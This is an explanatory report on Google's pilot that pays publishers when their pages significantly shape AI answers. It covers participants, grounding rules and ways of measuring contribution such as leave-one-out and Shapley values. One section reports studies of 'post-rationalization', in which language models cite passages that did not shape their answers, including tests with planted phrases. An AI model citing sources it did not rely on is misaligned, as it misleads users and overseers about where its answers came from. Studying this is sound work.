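# How Google's AI Contribution Pilot Measures and Pays for Publishers' Content

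## What is the AI contribution pilot?

The AI contribution pilot is a test programme in which Google pays selected websites when their pages contribute significantly to its AI-written answers. These answers appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search, and in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. Website owners join the pilot and track their earnings in Search Console, a free Google service that shows them how their pages appear in Search. By late September 2026, Google was paying roughly 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

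Google has said very little publicly about the pilot and has not published the payment formula. Most of the detail comes from screenshots and reporters' unnamed sources.

### The three products and Search Console

An AI Overview is a summary that Google generates with AI and shows on the results page alongside the usual links, without users having to ask for it. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the summaries as a core Search feature that users can't turn off, although they can select the "Web" filter after a search to see only text links. That probably helps explain the size of the audience, which Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* put at more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026.

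AI Mode is the conversational version of Search. It answers a user's question with AI-written text and links, and the user can then ask a follow-up. In the same June post, Google said AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience".

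The Gemini app is separate from Search and competes with chatbots such as ChatGPT. It passed one billion monthly users in the autumn, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to the October results of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Many people presumably use two or all three of these products, so adding the figures together would count them more than once.

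Search Console is Google's tool for people who run websites. Owners who have verified a site there can see how often Google showed its pages to searchers (each showing is an "impression") and how often people clicked. In June 2026 Google began adding reports on AI answers. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes separate reports of a site's impressions in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google also began testing a switch in Search Console that lets owners keep a site out of the AI features in Search, starting with a subset of owners in the UK.

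The reports and the switch are not part of the pilot, though all of them are in Search Console and arrived within months of each other. Participants also use Search Console to manage their payments, as Google explains in a help document that only they can open. According to the parts quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*, participants accept the programme's terms in their Search Console settings, enter their payment details there, check what they have earned and what has reached their bank account, and can cancel at any time.

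### How Google's AI produces an answer

Google pays publishers for the influence their content has on an answer while the AI is generating it, so the order of events matters. The fullest public description of the pilot is a guide for website owners that Google (2026) announced on 15 May.

When somebody asks a question, Google's ordinary ranking systems first retrieve relevant, current pages from its index, the store of web pages it has already collected. The model also writes related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out". In the guide's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the extra queries might cover the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to stop weeds from coming back. A page can enter this process only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it in ordinary results,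 and the owner has not opted the site out of the AI features.

Sometimes retrieval finds very little. In an explainer on its AI search features, Google calls these cases "data voids" and says it has tried to stop AI Overviews from appearing when the web has little good material on a question.

The model then writes a single answer that combines information from the retrieved pages. For the weedy lawn, it might take a warning about herbicides from one site and advice on mowing height from another, while a third retrieved page might contribute nothing to the text.

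After writing a response, the system may go back to the web. Google says in the help document that web content "may also confirm facts or be linked to" at this stage. So a link beside a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from the linked page. The system may have written the sentence first and then found a page to support it. The public guide does not make this clear, because Google describes writing and linking there as one process, in which its systems review the retrieved pages, generate a response and show links to pages that support it. Google separates the two stages in the help document and has a practical reason to do so, since only the writing stage can earn a participant money.

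The products do not all run on the same system. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* reports that a Google engineer described an AI Overview as a normal search with a few fan-out queries and an AI layer on top. The engineer said AI Mode also uses Search and fan-out queries, but runs on its own newer and bigger platform. Google's guide covers only Search, so it is an inference that the Gemini app follows the same sequence. The inference seems fairly safe, because Google describes one generation phase in the help document without distinguishing between the three products.

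### Grounding and training

Google uses "grounding" to mean supplying a model with retrieved pages so that its answer is based on them. It treats grounding as the same thing as retrieval-augmented generation, the more technical term.

Training is a different use of the same web pages, and it happens much earlier. Before anyone can use a model, its developer runs it over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal settings until it has picked up patterns of language and a good deal of factual knowledge. The model can then answer many questions without retrieving a page, but training can't supply information about anything that happened later, such as last night's score or this morning's price. Grounding supplies that information by fetching web pages for a particular answer. It also leaves a list of the pages fetched, which training mostly does not.

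The pilot concerns grounding. Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, wrote in a June 2026 post, *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, that Google was piloting a way to work with websites that improve the "freshness and factuality" of AI answers "through the process of grounding". Google does not offer payment for training under the pilot in that post or in the parts of the help document that reporters have quoted. On this reading, a publisher whose archive helped train Gemini years ago would earn nothing for that use under the pilot.

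Google's own controls also separate grounding from training, though not very neatly. The switch in Search Console stops Google from using a site to ground the AI features in Search, but Google states on the switch's help page that it does not affect training. To opt out of training, owners have to use an older control, Google-Extended. That control also covers grounding in the Gemini app, so an owner who wants to opt out of all grounding needs both.

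| Use of a page | In AI Overviews and AI Mode | In the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding an answer | Search Console switch | Google-Extended |
| Training the model | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |

### How the pilot became public

A person close to Google told The Information that the company began testing the pilot less than a year before the end of September 2026, which puts the start in autumn 2025 at the earliest. Google began without a launch, and nobody outside the company seems to have noticed for several months.

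The first sign of the pilot appeared on 13 April 2026, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) noted that Google's support pages now linked to an "AI contribution pilot". The linked page was not visible, and the site, which covers the search industry, had no screenshots. It guessed that Google was testing a statistics report like the one in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's equivalent of Search Console, with counts of citations and of the queries behind them. The guess was sensible given the pilot's name and where the links appeared, but it was wrong, and it did not mention payment.

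Erickson's policy post followed in June. In hindsight, it was Google's first public acknowledgement of the pilot, but it covers the pilot in a single sentence, under the heading "Broader Collaborations", and does not name it. That sentence does not mention payment either, although the items before and after it are explicit about money. One covers what Google pays news publishers under several programmes, and the other covers deals for specialised content that is not public. One of those news programmes, the "News AI pilot program", is separate from the AI contribution pilot despite the similar name.

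On 14 September, Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in the trade publication Digiday, in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, that Google had been quietly testing payments through Search Console. They drew on several industry sources and screenshots of the earnings panel. Google confirmed to them that the scheme existed, called it an early-stage pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content, and referred them to the June post. Outsiders can tell from this reply that Erickson's sentence and the hidden help page concern the same programme. Schwartz, who edits Search Engine Roundtable, published the welcome screen and extracts from the help document the same day, crediting Digiday.

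At the end of the month, The Information reported that the pilot involved roughly 100 publishers. It also gave an approximate start date and the first reported payment amounts, which range from under $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year.

That article appears to be the latest reporting on the pilot itself as of early December 2026. Google has not announced a wider release, a formula or an end date. As of the start of December, its online guide for website owners explains grounding and fan-out and lists the Search Console figures that owners can use to track their visibility in AI answers, but does not mention the pilot.

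### How reliable the sources are

Google's on-the-record statements establish that the pilot exists, that it concerns grounding and that Google regards it as an experiment, but little else. Erickson also uses the June post to argue for industry collaboration over "top-down, fragmented regulations", so the post is likely to present Google's dealings with publishers in a good light.

The help document is better evidence of how the pilot works, because Google wrote it for the publishers it pays and would have to deal with their complaints if it were misleading. However, outsiders have only extracts, so Google could revise the text without their noticing. Schwartz could not open the page in April or September and worked from Digiday's material.

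The reported numbers all come from unnamed sources. Some of these sources run participating sites and know what they are paid, but they have no obvious way of knowing what other sites earn or how many are taking part. Only The Information reports the figure of about 100 participants, which it attributes to people familiar with the tests. Two weeks earlier, Davies and Guaglione reported that Google had approached "at least dozens" of publishers, but they could not get a number confirmed. The two reports are compatible, but they count different things, since some publishers that Google approached may have declined. The figure of about 100 is best treated as a decent estimate for one point in September.

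Retellings of The Information's article also call for some caution. The article is behind a paywall, and many readers will know it through Schwartz (2026), *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, which quotes long passages from it. The quotations are useful, but Schwartz's framing is less precise. His headline suggests that all of the roughly 100 publishers receive 0.1% of their advertising revenue, but the passage he quotes applies that figure to "several small to midsize blogs and websites" and gives it as an upper limit. He also introduces one passage as if a single publisher had signed a $1 million deal and then earned less than $1,000, when The Information was describing one large earner and, separately, some much smaller sites.

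## Who takes part, and how were they chosen?

Google chooses who can join the AI contribution pilot and has not said how. It approached publishers, and there is no known way to apply. Nobody seems to have publicly named a participant. Outsiders have only a rough description of the participants as mostly small and mid-sized publishers, by no means all of them in news.

### How many publishers are involved

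Davies and Guaglione report that Google approached "at least dozens" of publishers, while The Information reports that it pays roughly 100. Google has probably approached more publishers than it pays, with the number enrolled somewhere in between. Some publishers said no, and others may have accepted but earned nothing yet, or earned less than the local payment thresholds mentioned in the help document.

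The figures of "dozens" on 14 September and "100" two weeks later could both have been true on the same day, since 100 is also "at least dozens", so they don't show that the pilot doubled in size. We also can't work out an acceptance rate from them, because Google might have approached 120 publishers to get 100, or 1,000.

The pilot has grown since it started. The Information describes one publisher that joined early and another that joined a few months before the article. If the pilot started less than a year before the article with no paid publishers, Google must have added more than eight a month on average, although most of them could have joined in a single month.

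It is also unclear what counts as one publisher, since a publishing company can own dozens of sites. The Information counts "digital publishers", but Rijo (2026), summarising its article in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, writes "roughly 100 websites". If The Information's wording is accurate, the pilot could cover several hundred sites.

Some larger numbers in Google's posts are for its separate News AI pilot. That programme had more than 200 publications in June 2026 and 400 by mid-October, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). Its growth is not evidence about the AI contribution pilot.

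### The mix of participants

Davies and Guaglione report that the pilot has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones, and that it has expanded far beyond news. Even so, Google may have approached many large publishers. Several of them declined, according to Rijo's summary of The Information's article.

Keys (2026), in *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search*, gives nearly the opposite impression, describing a programme aimed at "some larger news publishers". This is probably a misreading of The Information's article, which Keys was retelling. Keys cites no other source for the number or type of participants, and the passages Schwartz quotes from that article refer to "small to midsize blogs and websites".

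Keys also calls the publisher earning more than $1 million a year large, which may be a guess based on the size of the payment. The Information reports only that this publisher joined early and that the pilot provides a larger share of its revenue than it does for the publisher that joined later. If that share were 5%, for example, the publisher's revenue would be around $20 million a year, which is small compared with that of a major newspaper group.

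The participants include anime and gaming sites, which Rijo mentions as examples of niche sites with committed readerships. Such sites tend to earn more than others in the pilot.

It is less clear whether news publishers take part. Erickson introduced the pilot in June with the words "Beyond news", which could mean that it is for sites outside news or that it is in addition to Google's news programmes. Davies and Guaglione describe the scheme as having "widened far beyond news publishers", so it presumably includes some, which favours the second reading. "Widened" also suggests that news publishers came first, though one verb is weak evidence for that. Google has not said whether a publication in the News AI pilot can also join this one.

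### What Google may have looked for

As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have published selection criteria for the pilot, such as an eligibility rule, a list of countries or a minimum audience. No expansion has been reported since September.

The closest thing to a selection criterion is Erickson's description of the partners as websites whose content "meaningfully contributes" to fresh and accurate AI answers. Google might have chosen the partners on that basis. Its own systems retrieve the pages, so it could presumably rank sites by how much its answers rely on them and invite those near the top. But the phrase might equally describe what Google is paying for rather than how it chose the partners.

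It seems more likely that Google deliberately included some variety than that it simply invited its top sources, but this is a guess. One weak piece of evidence is that some sites have earned less than $1,000 over several months, which would be odd if Google had invited only the heaviest contributors, unless it pays very little for each contribution. Google also has a good reason to try its method on different kinds of site if it wants to learn how to reward content.

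Because of how the pilot works, a participant needs a site in Search Console and pages that are eligible for Google's AI answers. A vast number of sites would meet both conditions, so the conditions do not explain why Google chose this particular hundred.

There is even less evidence about which countries the participants are in. According to the help document, tax deductions and "local payment thresholds" may change the amount that reaches a participant's bank account. This suggests Google wrote the document for participants in more than one country, although it could also be standard wording from another of its payment schemes.

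### Joining and leaving

Google approaches publishers, and those with access see a welcome screen in Search Console. The screen is headed "Start earning with AI contribution pilot", according to Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026). The publisher then accepts the Program Terms and enters its payment details. Once it has opted in, it sees an earnings panel with a monthly figure.

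In Schwartz's extracts from the help document, Google tells publishers to accept the terms "to start earning". This suggests that Google does not pay for answers it generated before a publisher joined, even if it had used the publisher's pages for years.

Site owners without an invitation seem to have had almost no way to learn about the pilot. Search Engine Roundtable noticed the hidden help page in April and asked readers whether they could see the report and share screenshots. Many of its readers work with Search Console for a living, yet five months later Schwartz was still relying on Digiday's screenshots. Either very few of them had access, or those who did kept quiet. The terms may require confidentiality, but Google does not appear to have published them.

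Digital Matters, a technology site, argues that this way of joining matters more than the money. An ordinary AI licensing deal requires a lawyer and an audience large enough for an AI company to want to negotiate. A panel in Search Console requires neither, so in principle Google could offer payment to an association that publishes forty articles a year. This is a fair point about what the pilot could become, but a small site still needs Google to pick it. The article's claim that there is "no contract to review" goes too far, since the Program Terms are presumably a contract, although publishers don't seem to negotiate them.

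A participant can cancel at any time, but as far as is known, canceling does not remove its pages from Google's AI answers. A publisher that cancels or never joins can expect Google to keep using its pages without payment unless it opts out of grounding through the Search Console switch and Google-Extended. Google has not said publicly what happens to unpaid earnings when a participant leaves.

### Why publishers join or stay out

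A small publisher can often realistically choose only between a little money and none, because Google can use its pages whether or not it joins, and no AI company is likely to offer it a negotiated deal. Joining takes a few steps in a tool the publisher probably already uses, and it can reverse the decision later. These reasons may be enough to explain why the pilot has appealed more to smaller publishers, even if the payments disappoint them.

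Some participants also see the pilot as a chance to learn what content is valuable to Google's AI and to adapt their own to match, according to the passages Schwartz quotes from The Information. Payments are a more direct signal of value than counts of links or impressions, but participants may not learn much from them, because the panel shows a monthly total without explaining it, and payments go up and down for no stated reason. A gaming site that published twenty detailed guides in March and earned more in April could not tell whether the guides had caused the rise or whether a popular new game had sent more people to Google with questions.

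Publishers that take part don't necessarily approve of the arrangement. An executive at one participating publisher told The Information, in another passage Schwartz quotes, that Google seemed to be trying out a type of deal in which it takes what publishers have written and sets the price by itself.

The amounts discouraged other publishers from joining. Digital Matters, citing Digiday, reports that one unnamed executive called the early payments "peanuts" compared with advertising revenue, and another said the "lowball numbers" did not make opting in worthwhile.

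The larger publishers that declined hope that staying out will push Google towards a better offer, Rijo reports, citing The Information. They have some reason to hope, since Google already pays news publishers for content under other programmes. A large publisher may also worry that accepting a low price now would weaken its position in later talks with Google or another AI company. But refusing the money puts little pressure on Google if it can keep using the publisher's pages. To withhold its content as well, a publisher would have to block grounding and lose its place in the AI answers, along with any visits from them. Google would be much less likely to notice if a small site did this.

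### What a hand-picked group can show

Because Google chose whom to approach, the participants' results may be a poor guide to what other websites would earn. As an invented example, suppose Google's answers rely heavily on 100 of 10,000 websites. Each of those 100 would earn $50,000 a year, and each of the other 9,900 would earn $100. If Google invited only the top 100, the average payment in the pilot would be $50,000 a year, while the average across all 10,000 sites would be about $600.

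The real pilot is evidently not that lopsided, since it includes sites that earn very little. But without knowing how Google chose the participants, an outsider can't tell whether they earn more or less than typical sites would.

Publishers that found the offer too low, including several of the larger ones, stayed out, which skews the sample further. The pilot therefore offers little evidence of what it would cost Google to pay big publishers in the same way, or of what payment they would accept. The participants' willingness to join also doesn't show that publishers in general find the terms fair, because those who disagreed most strongly are likely to be missing.

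Reporters have learned the earnings of only some of the participants. The Information gives separate figures for two publishers and describes several smaller sites together. It gives no average or median for all of the roughly 100 participants, and people with unusually high or low payments may be more inclined to talk about them.

The participants may also become less typical over time. If some successfully adapt their content to suit Google's AI, their later earnings will partly reflect that effort, which sites outside the pilot have had less reason to make.

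Google could partly address the problem by inviting a random sample of all the sites whose pages it uses for grounding and publishing the results. Refusals would still skew the sample, but Google could publish the number of refusals so that outsiders could see how many sites were missing. Google may well have internal figures for sites that have never joined, since it can presumably run its measurement on them and calculate what it would have paid.

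Even if the participants had been chosen at random, their earnings might not show what publishers would earn once many more sites joined. If Google pays a set rate for each contribution, new participants need not reduce anyone's earnings. If it divides a fixed budget, each new participant leaves less for the rest, so a publisher could earn much more as one of 100 participants than as one of 100,000. Google has not said which method is closer to what it does.

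## Which uses of a page earn money?

A page earns money only if it significantly influences an AI answer while Google's system is writing that answer. Google states this rule in the help document, but nobody outside Google knows what counts as significant.

### The rule in the help document

In the extracts Schwartz published, Google tells participants that they can earn money when their content "contributes significantly to the creation of AI-generated responses" that users see in the Gemini app, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Only the phase in which web content "can significantly influence what response is generated" counts. Confirming a fact or providing a link after the response has been generated doesn't qualify.

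Google refers to "your pages" accruing earnings, so a site presumably earns money through particular pages and not for being a trusted source in general. Those pages would presumably earn nothing from an answer that Google generated but never showed to a user.

The quoted extracts don't make payment depend on a click, or on Google showing a link to the page at all.

### Four pages and one answer

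Suppose somebody asks AI Mode why their sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. (A starter is a live mixture of flour and water that bakers keep going by feeding it fresh flour.) Four websites are involved, all in the pilot.

Google's system retrieves a popular bread recipe and a baking blog's post about neglected starters. The post explains that the starter has run out of food and recommends feeding it twice a day until the smell goes away. The recipe calls for a starter but doesn't mention smells. The model bases its answer on the post's explanation and advice, and takes nothing from the recipe.

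The system then checks what it has written against a university page on fermentation, which confirms that a hungry starter can smell like this. Finally, it links to a flour company's guide to starter care, which gives much the same advice as the blog.

Only the blog earns money. The recipe was available to the model at the right time, but it made no difference to the answer. The university page and the flour company's guide are accurate and relevant, but the system found them after the answer was written.

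The person who asked the question might see a link to the flour company and none to the blog, and might reasonably assume that the advice came from the flour company. The blog would still qualify under the quoted rule. If the system had instead retrieved the flour company's guide at the start and written the answer from it, the flour company would have earned the money for that same page.

### Payment does not follow citations

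Some press coverage has blurred the rule that links added after the response don't count. In his article of 30 September, Schwartz writes that payments "supposedly" depend on how much each source contributes, "such as what Google cites", but he later quotes the help document, where Google excludes those links. The Information, whose reporting Schwartz was summarising, also describes the payments as based on how much publishers' content contributes.

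A site could have thousands of links and very low earnings without Google having broken its own rule. Sites with a lot of links may well tend to earn more, since a page that shaped an answer is an obvious page to link to. People can easily mistake links for what Google pays for, because links are usually the only sign of an answer's sources that outsiders can see.

In the example, Google used all four pages in some sense but paid for only one, so it is also too broad to say that Google pays publishers for "using" their content.

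### Causing an answer and supporting it

Researchers had terms for this distinction before the pilot. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that two research fields had been using the word "attribution" for different things.

Corroborative attribution means finding a source that supports a statement. The source might contain the statement word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. It doesn't matter which model wrote the statement, or whether the model ever saw the source. The university page would support the answer about the starter even if a baker had written the answer.

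Contributive attribution means finding a source that helped cause the statement. Worledge and colleagues define it by comparison with what would have happened without the source, and score it from 0 to 1. Their main definition concerns training data, so it compares the model with one trained without that source. In an appendix, they suggest a version for text supplied along with the question, which is how grounding works. This version compares the model's answer with what it would have written without the page.

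Google pays for something very close to contributive attribution in that second sense, although it doesn't use the term in the quoted extracts. Worledge and colleagues also mention compensating authors as a possible use of contributive attribution.

A page can cause a statement without supporting it. Suppose the model misread the baking blog and told the user to feed the starter twice a week. The blog would have caused the error even though it gave different advice. The blog would still seem to qualify for payment, because the quoted rule doesn't require the answer to be accurate. Google might not want to pay in such cases, since Erickson says the pilot is about content that improves the "factuality" of answers.

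### Harder cases

The sourdough example is easy because only one page influenced the answer. The quoted rule gives much less guidance when several pages influenced the answer or when a page's influence is hard to see.

Suppose Google retrieves both the baking blog and a cookery magazine that gives the same explanation. If one page were missing, the model would have used the other. Neither page therefore seems to have contributed anything if we remove one at a time, yet removing both might ruin the answer. Google could split the credit, pay both in full or pay neither.

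The quoted rule also gives no preference to whoever published the information first. If one site rewrites another's reporting and Google retrieves only the rewrite, the rewrite is the page that influenced the answer.

A little evidence suggests that duplication lowers earnings. The niche subjects that tend to earn more also have less competing coverage, according to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a partly AI-written summary of other outlets' reporting. But Google might retrieve those sites more often because it has fewer alternatives, so this doesn't tell us how it treats two pages retrieved together.

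A page that changes only one word of an answer can matter a lot or not at all. Suppose somebody asks whether a particular baby monitor is safe to use. Several old reviews suggest that it is, but the manufacturer recalled it this morning, and a news report about the recall changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Another page might only change "big" to "large", which doesn't matter.

Worledge and colleagues propose separating these cases by comparing meanings. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed to that answer if the model would have said "at least 3,000 kilometres" without it. If the model would have said "3,475,000 metres", the source did not contribute, because the information is the same. Google hasn't said whether it compares meanings or wording. Erickson's emphasis on freshness and factuality suggests it compares meanings,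 and it would be strange to pay less for the recall report because the answer was short.

A model that has already learned that a leap year has 366 days can say so without retrieving anything. If Google retrieves a calendar site anyway, removing that page wouldn't change the answer, so by this test the page contributed nothing, even if the model copied the number from it.

This probably favours publishers of new or unusual information over those that explain well-known facts. It could also frustrate publishers with large archives. The pilot doesn't appear to pay for training, and if the model learned a fact from a publisher's page that way, the publisher may be less likely to earn anything when Google later retrieves the same page.

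Google excludes pages that confirm facts after the system has written a response, but the quoted extracts don't cover pages that lead to a correction. If the university page had contradicted the answer about the starter and caused the system to rewrite its answer, the page would have influenced what the user saw. It would make sense to treat the rewrite as a new round of generation, in which case the page could qualify.

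### What counts as "significantly"?

Google has not published a threshold. It uses "significantly" in the help document and "meaningfully" in its June post, but defines neither. Abu-Fadel, citing the technology site Ars Technica, writes that participants say Google hasn't made clear to them what counts as a meaningful contribution. Davies and Guaglione report that Google itself judges whether content has met the standard.

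The word suggests that a page earns nothing if its contribution falls below some minimum. The Information's description suggests that the size of the contribution matters too. Google could easily be doing both, ignoring small contributions and paying for the rest according to their size.

A minimum level of influence could greatly affect what some sites earn. Suppose Google measured influence as a percentage and ignored anything under 20%. A reference site that supplied 10% of each of 1,000 answers would earn nothing. A specialist site that supplied 50% of each of 200 answers would earn money on all of them, even though both sites had the same total influence. In a long answer that draws on many pages, every page could fall below the minimum. These numbers are invented, and Google may not use percentages at all.

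### Do citations show which pages a model used?

The difference between citation and contribution would hardly matter to publishers if AI systems reliably cited the pages that shaped their answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that writes its own citations does this. The paper calls a citation "correct" if the cited document supports the statement, and "faithful" if the document also affected what the model wrote.

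A correct citation is unfaithful if the model didn't rely on the cited page to write its answer. Wallat and colleagues call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from its training and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. They consider citations unfaithful by design when a system writes the answer first and looks for sources in a separate step. The links that Google adds after generating a response seem to fit that description.

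The experiment used Command R+, which the AI company Cohere trained to write grounded answers. The researchers took questions that real users had asked and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. After the model answered with citations, they copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added words gave the model no useful information, so it had no good reason to cite that passage for the phrase.

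The model still cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated document, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% figure comes from a test designed to induce unfaithful citations, and ordinary citations could be much more reliable. Wallat and colleagues therefore go too far when they summarise the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful.

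Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They also worked out how often the model would cite each passage without the planted words, which the original test had not done, and subtracted that from the rate with those words. They required exactly one citation per sentence and counted a case only if the sentence matching the original claim cited the altered passage.

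Both teams used questions from the same collection, Natural Questions:

| Where the researchers planted the words | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| A passage from an unrelated document | 12% | 10.8% |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there. It may not have needed either passage, since models learn facts like the casting of a famous film in training.

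The added comparison matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan got rates of 79% to 90% with a looser count that accepted a citation anywhere in the answer, but those rates were high because they had selected passages that the model cited before anyone planted anything. This might explain some of Wallat and colleagues' 55%, depending on how strictly they counted. It can't explain their 57%, because the model had not previously cited those passages. The remaining gap could come from the different models or from the citation format, since Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase.

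Khan and Bhuyan also found rates of 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, but only 2.9% on a set that used ordinary web text. The last figure is the most relevant to Google's products and is fairly reassuring, although planting four words is only one way to catch an unfaithful citation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that in the failures, a model told to answer from the passages could simply be following its instructions when it cites an altered passage, because that passage does contain the words.

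Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three versions of the same model that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web text. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and the models worked from fixed passages instead of searching.

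Neither team tested Google's products, and both used models from 2024 that are far weaker than the current Gemini models. So we can't use their percentages to estimate how many of Google's links point to pages that didn't shape the answer. Google's statement that it may link to pages after generating a response is better evidence that such links exist. Google hasn't said how often it does this, so a publisher can't tell how many of the links that Search Console counts could have earned money.

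## How could a page's contribution be measured?

Google has not disclosed how it measures a page's contribution to an answer. Researchers have published several methods that could measure it, but there is no evidence that the pilot uses any of them. The choice of method would matter a lot to publishers, because a page that gets no credit under one method can get a third of the credit under another.

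### Comparing the texts

The approach that takes the least computation is to compare the finished answer with each page and credit the pages that resemble it most. A program can count the words and phrases they share. It can also turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how close the lists are. Neither method requires rerunning the model that wrote the answer.

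Similarity is a weak guide to influence, though. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity of meaning as one way to find the sentences that led a model to write a statement, and the paper's own method (described below) consistently did better. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) tested a similarity score that works roughly word by word, but the score couldn't distinguish similar wording from relevant content.

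A page can also resemble an answer just because both cover the same facts. In the sourdough example, the flour company's guide would probably score nearly as high as the baking blog, even though the system found the guide only after writing the answer. Google could avoid that particular mistake by comparing the answer only with pages the model was given before it wrote.

### Removing one page at a time

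A more direct test, called leave-one-out, measures how much the answer changes when a page is removed. The system writes an answer from all the retrieved pages, then writes it again leaving out one page at a time, so eight pages need eight extra runs.

There are two common ways to measure the change. The system can write a new answer without the page and have a second model grade both versions. Or it can keep the original answer and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it without the page. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Google can presumably read those probabilities from its own models, but a publisher can't.

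Suppose a complete answer is worth 100 points. Pages A and B each supply the same 60 points, and page C alone supplies the other 40. If we remove either A or B, the answer is still worth 100, because the model can use the other. If we remove C, the answer drops to 60. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B 0 points each and C 40. No page gets credit for the other 60 points, as with the baking blog and the cookery magazine.

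This problem was known before AI search. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), a paper on dividing revenue among data sellers, points out that two sellers with identical data would each get nothing.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect of repeated facts on AI answers. They used long documents such as financial reports, where a chart and a sentence may both give the same figure. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they first hid the passage or chart that the benchmark listed as the source, then hid all the copies they had found of the fact. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed source was hidden but not when all the known copies were. In those cases, a leave-one-out test would have counted the source as unnecessary, although the answer depended on the fact in it.

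These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, and the researchers had picked questions with a copy outside the listed source. In their wider samples, 20% of the questions in one benchmark and 28% in another had such a copy. Pages that a search engine retrieves for a single question may well overlap more, since it picks them all for covering the same thing.

One of the four models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, still answered 53% of its questions correctly with every known copy hidden. It may have used other clues in the document or, as with the leap year, facts learned in training.

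### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, deals with overlap by testing pages in combination. We imagine the pages arriving one at a time and credit each with whatever it adds on arrival. Then we repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For pages A, B and C there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
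|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **40** |

A and B now split the 60 points that they both supply, and the scores add up to 100. The general formula for page i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

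Here n is the number of pages, S is any group of pages without page i, |S| is the number of pages in S, and v is the value of an answer written from a given group. The exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the pages in S arrive before page i, and the second is the value page i then adds. The Σ means we sum over every possible S.

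For page A, the empty group contributes 1/3 × 60 = 20, and the group containing only C contributes 1/6 × 60 = 10. Any group containing B contributes nothing, so A's total is 30.

The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule with four properties that most people would call fair. The scores add up to the whole value. Two pages that always add the same amount get the same score. A page that never adds anything gets zero. And a page's scores for separate answers can be added together, which is convenient for monthly payments.

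The formula doesn't include a method for finding v. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) used an AI grader in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*. They wrote 48 questions about 24 Amazon products and retrieved eight customer reviews for each question. Eight reviews make 255 possible groups, and GPT-4o wrote a summary from each group. It graded each summary from 0 to 10 for how much information it covered, and the researchers averaged four grades per summary.

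One question was about the quality of a games controller. A review saying that this controller worked, unlike one from eBay, scored 1.83, while a review that mostly praised the fast shipping scored 0.17. Those scores seem reasonable, but a review that called the controller "Nice new and crispy" and otherwise praised it in general terms scored 1.61, slightly more than one saying that these controllers last much longer than other brands. The Shapley value can't correct a poor grade, because it divides up whatever the grader measures.

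The calculation is also expensive. It cost about $1.30 per question, and each additional page doubles the number of groups, so 20 pages would make more than a million groups. Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Perplexity, an AI search company with 400 million queries a month, would have to spend $520 million a month, or about $8.3 million with a much cheaper model.

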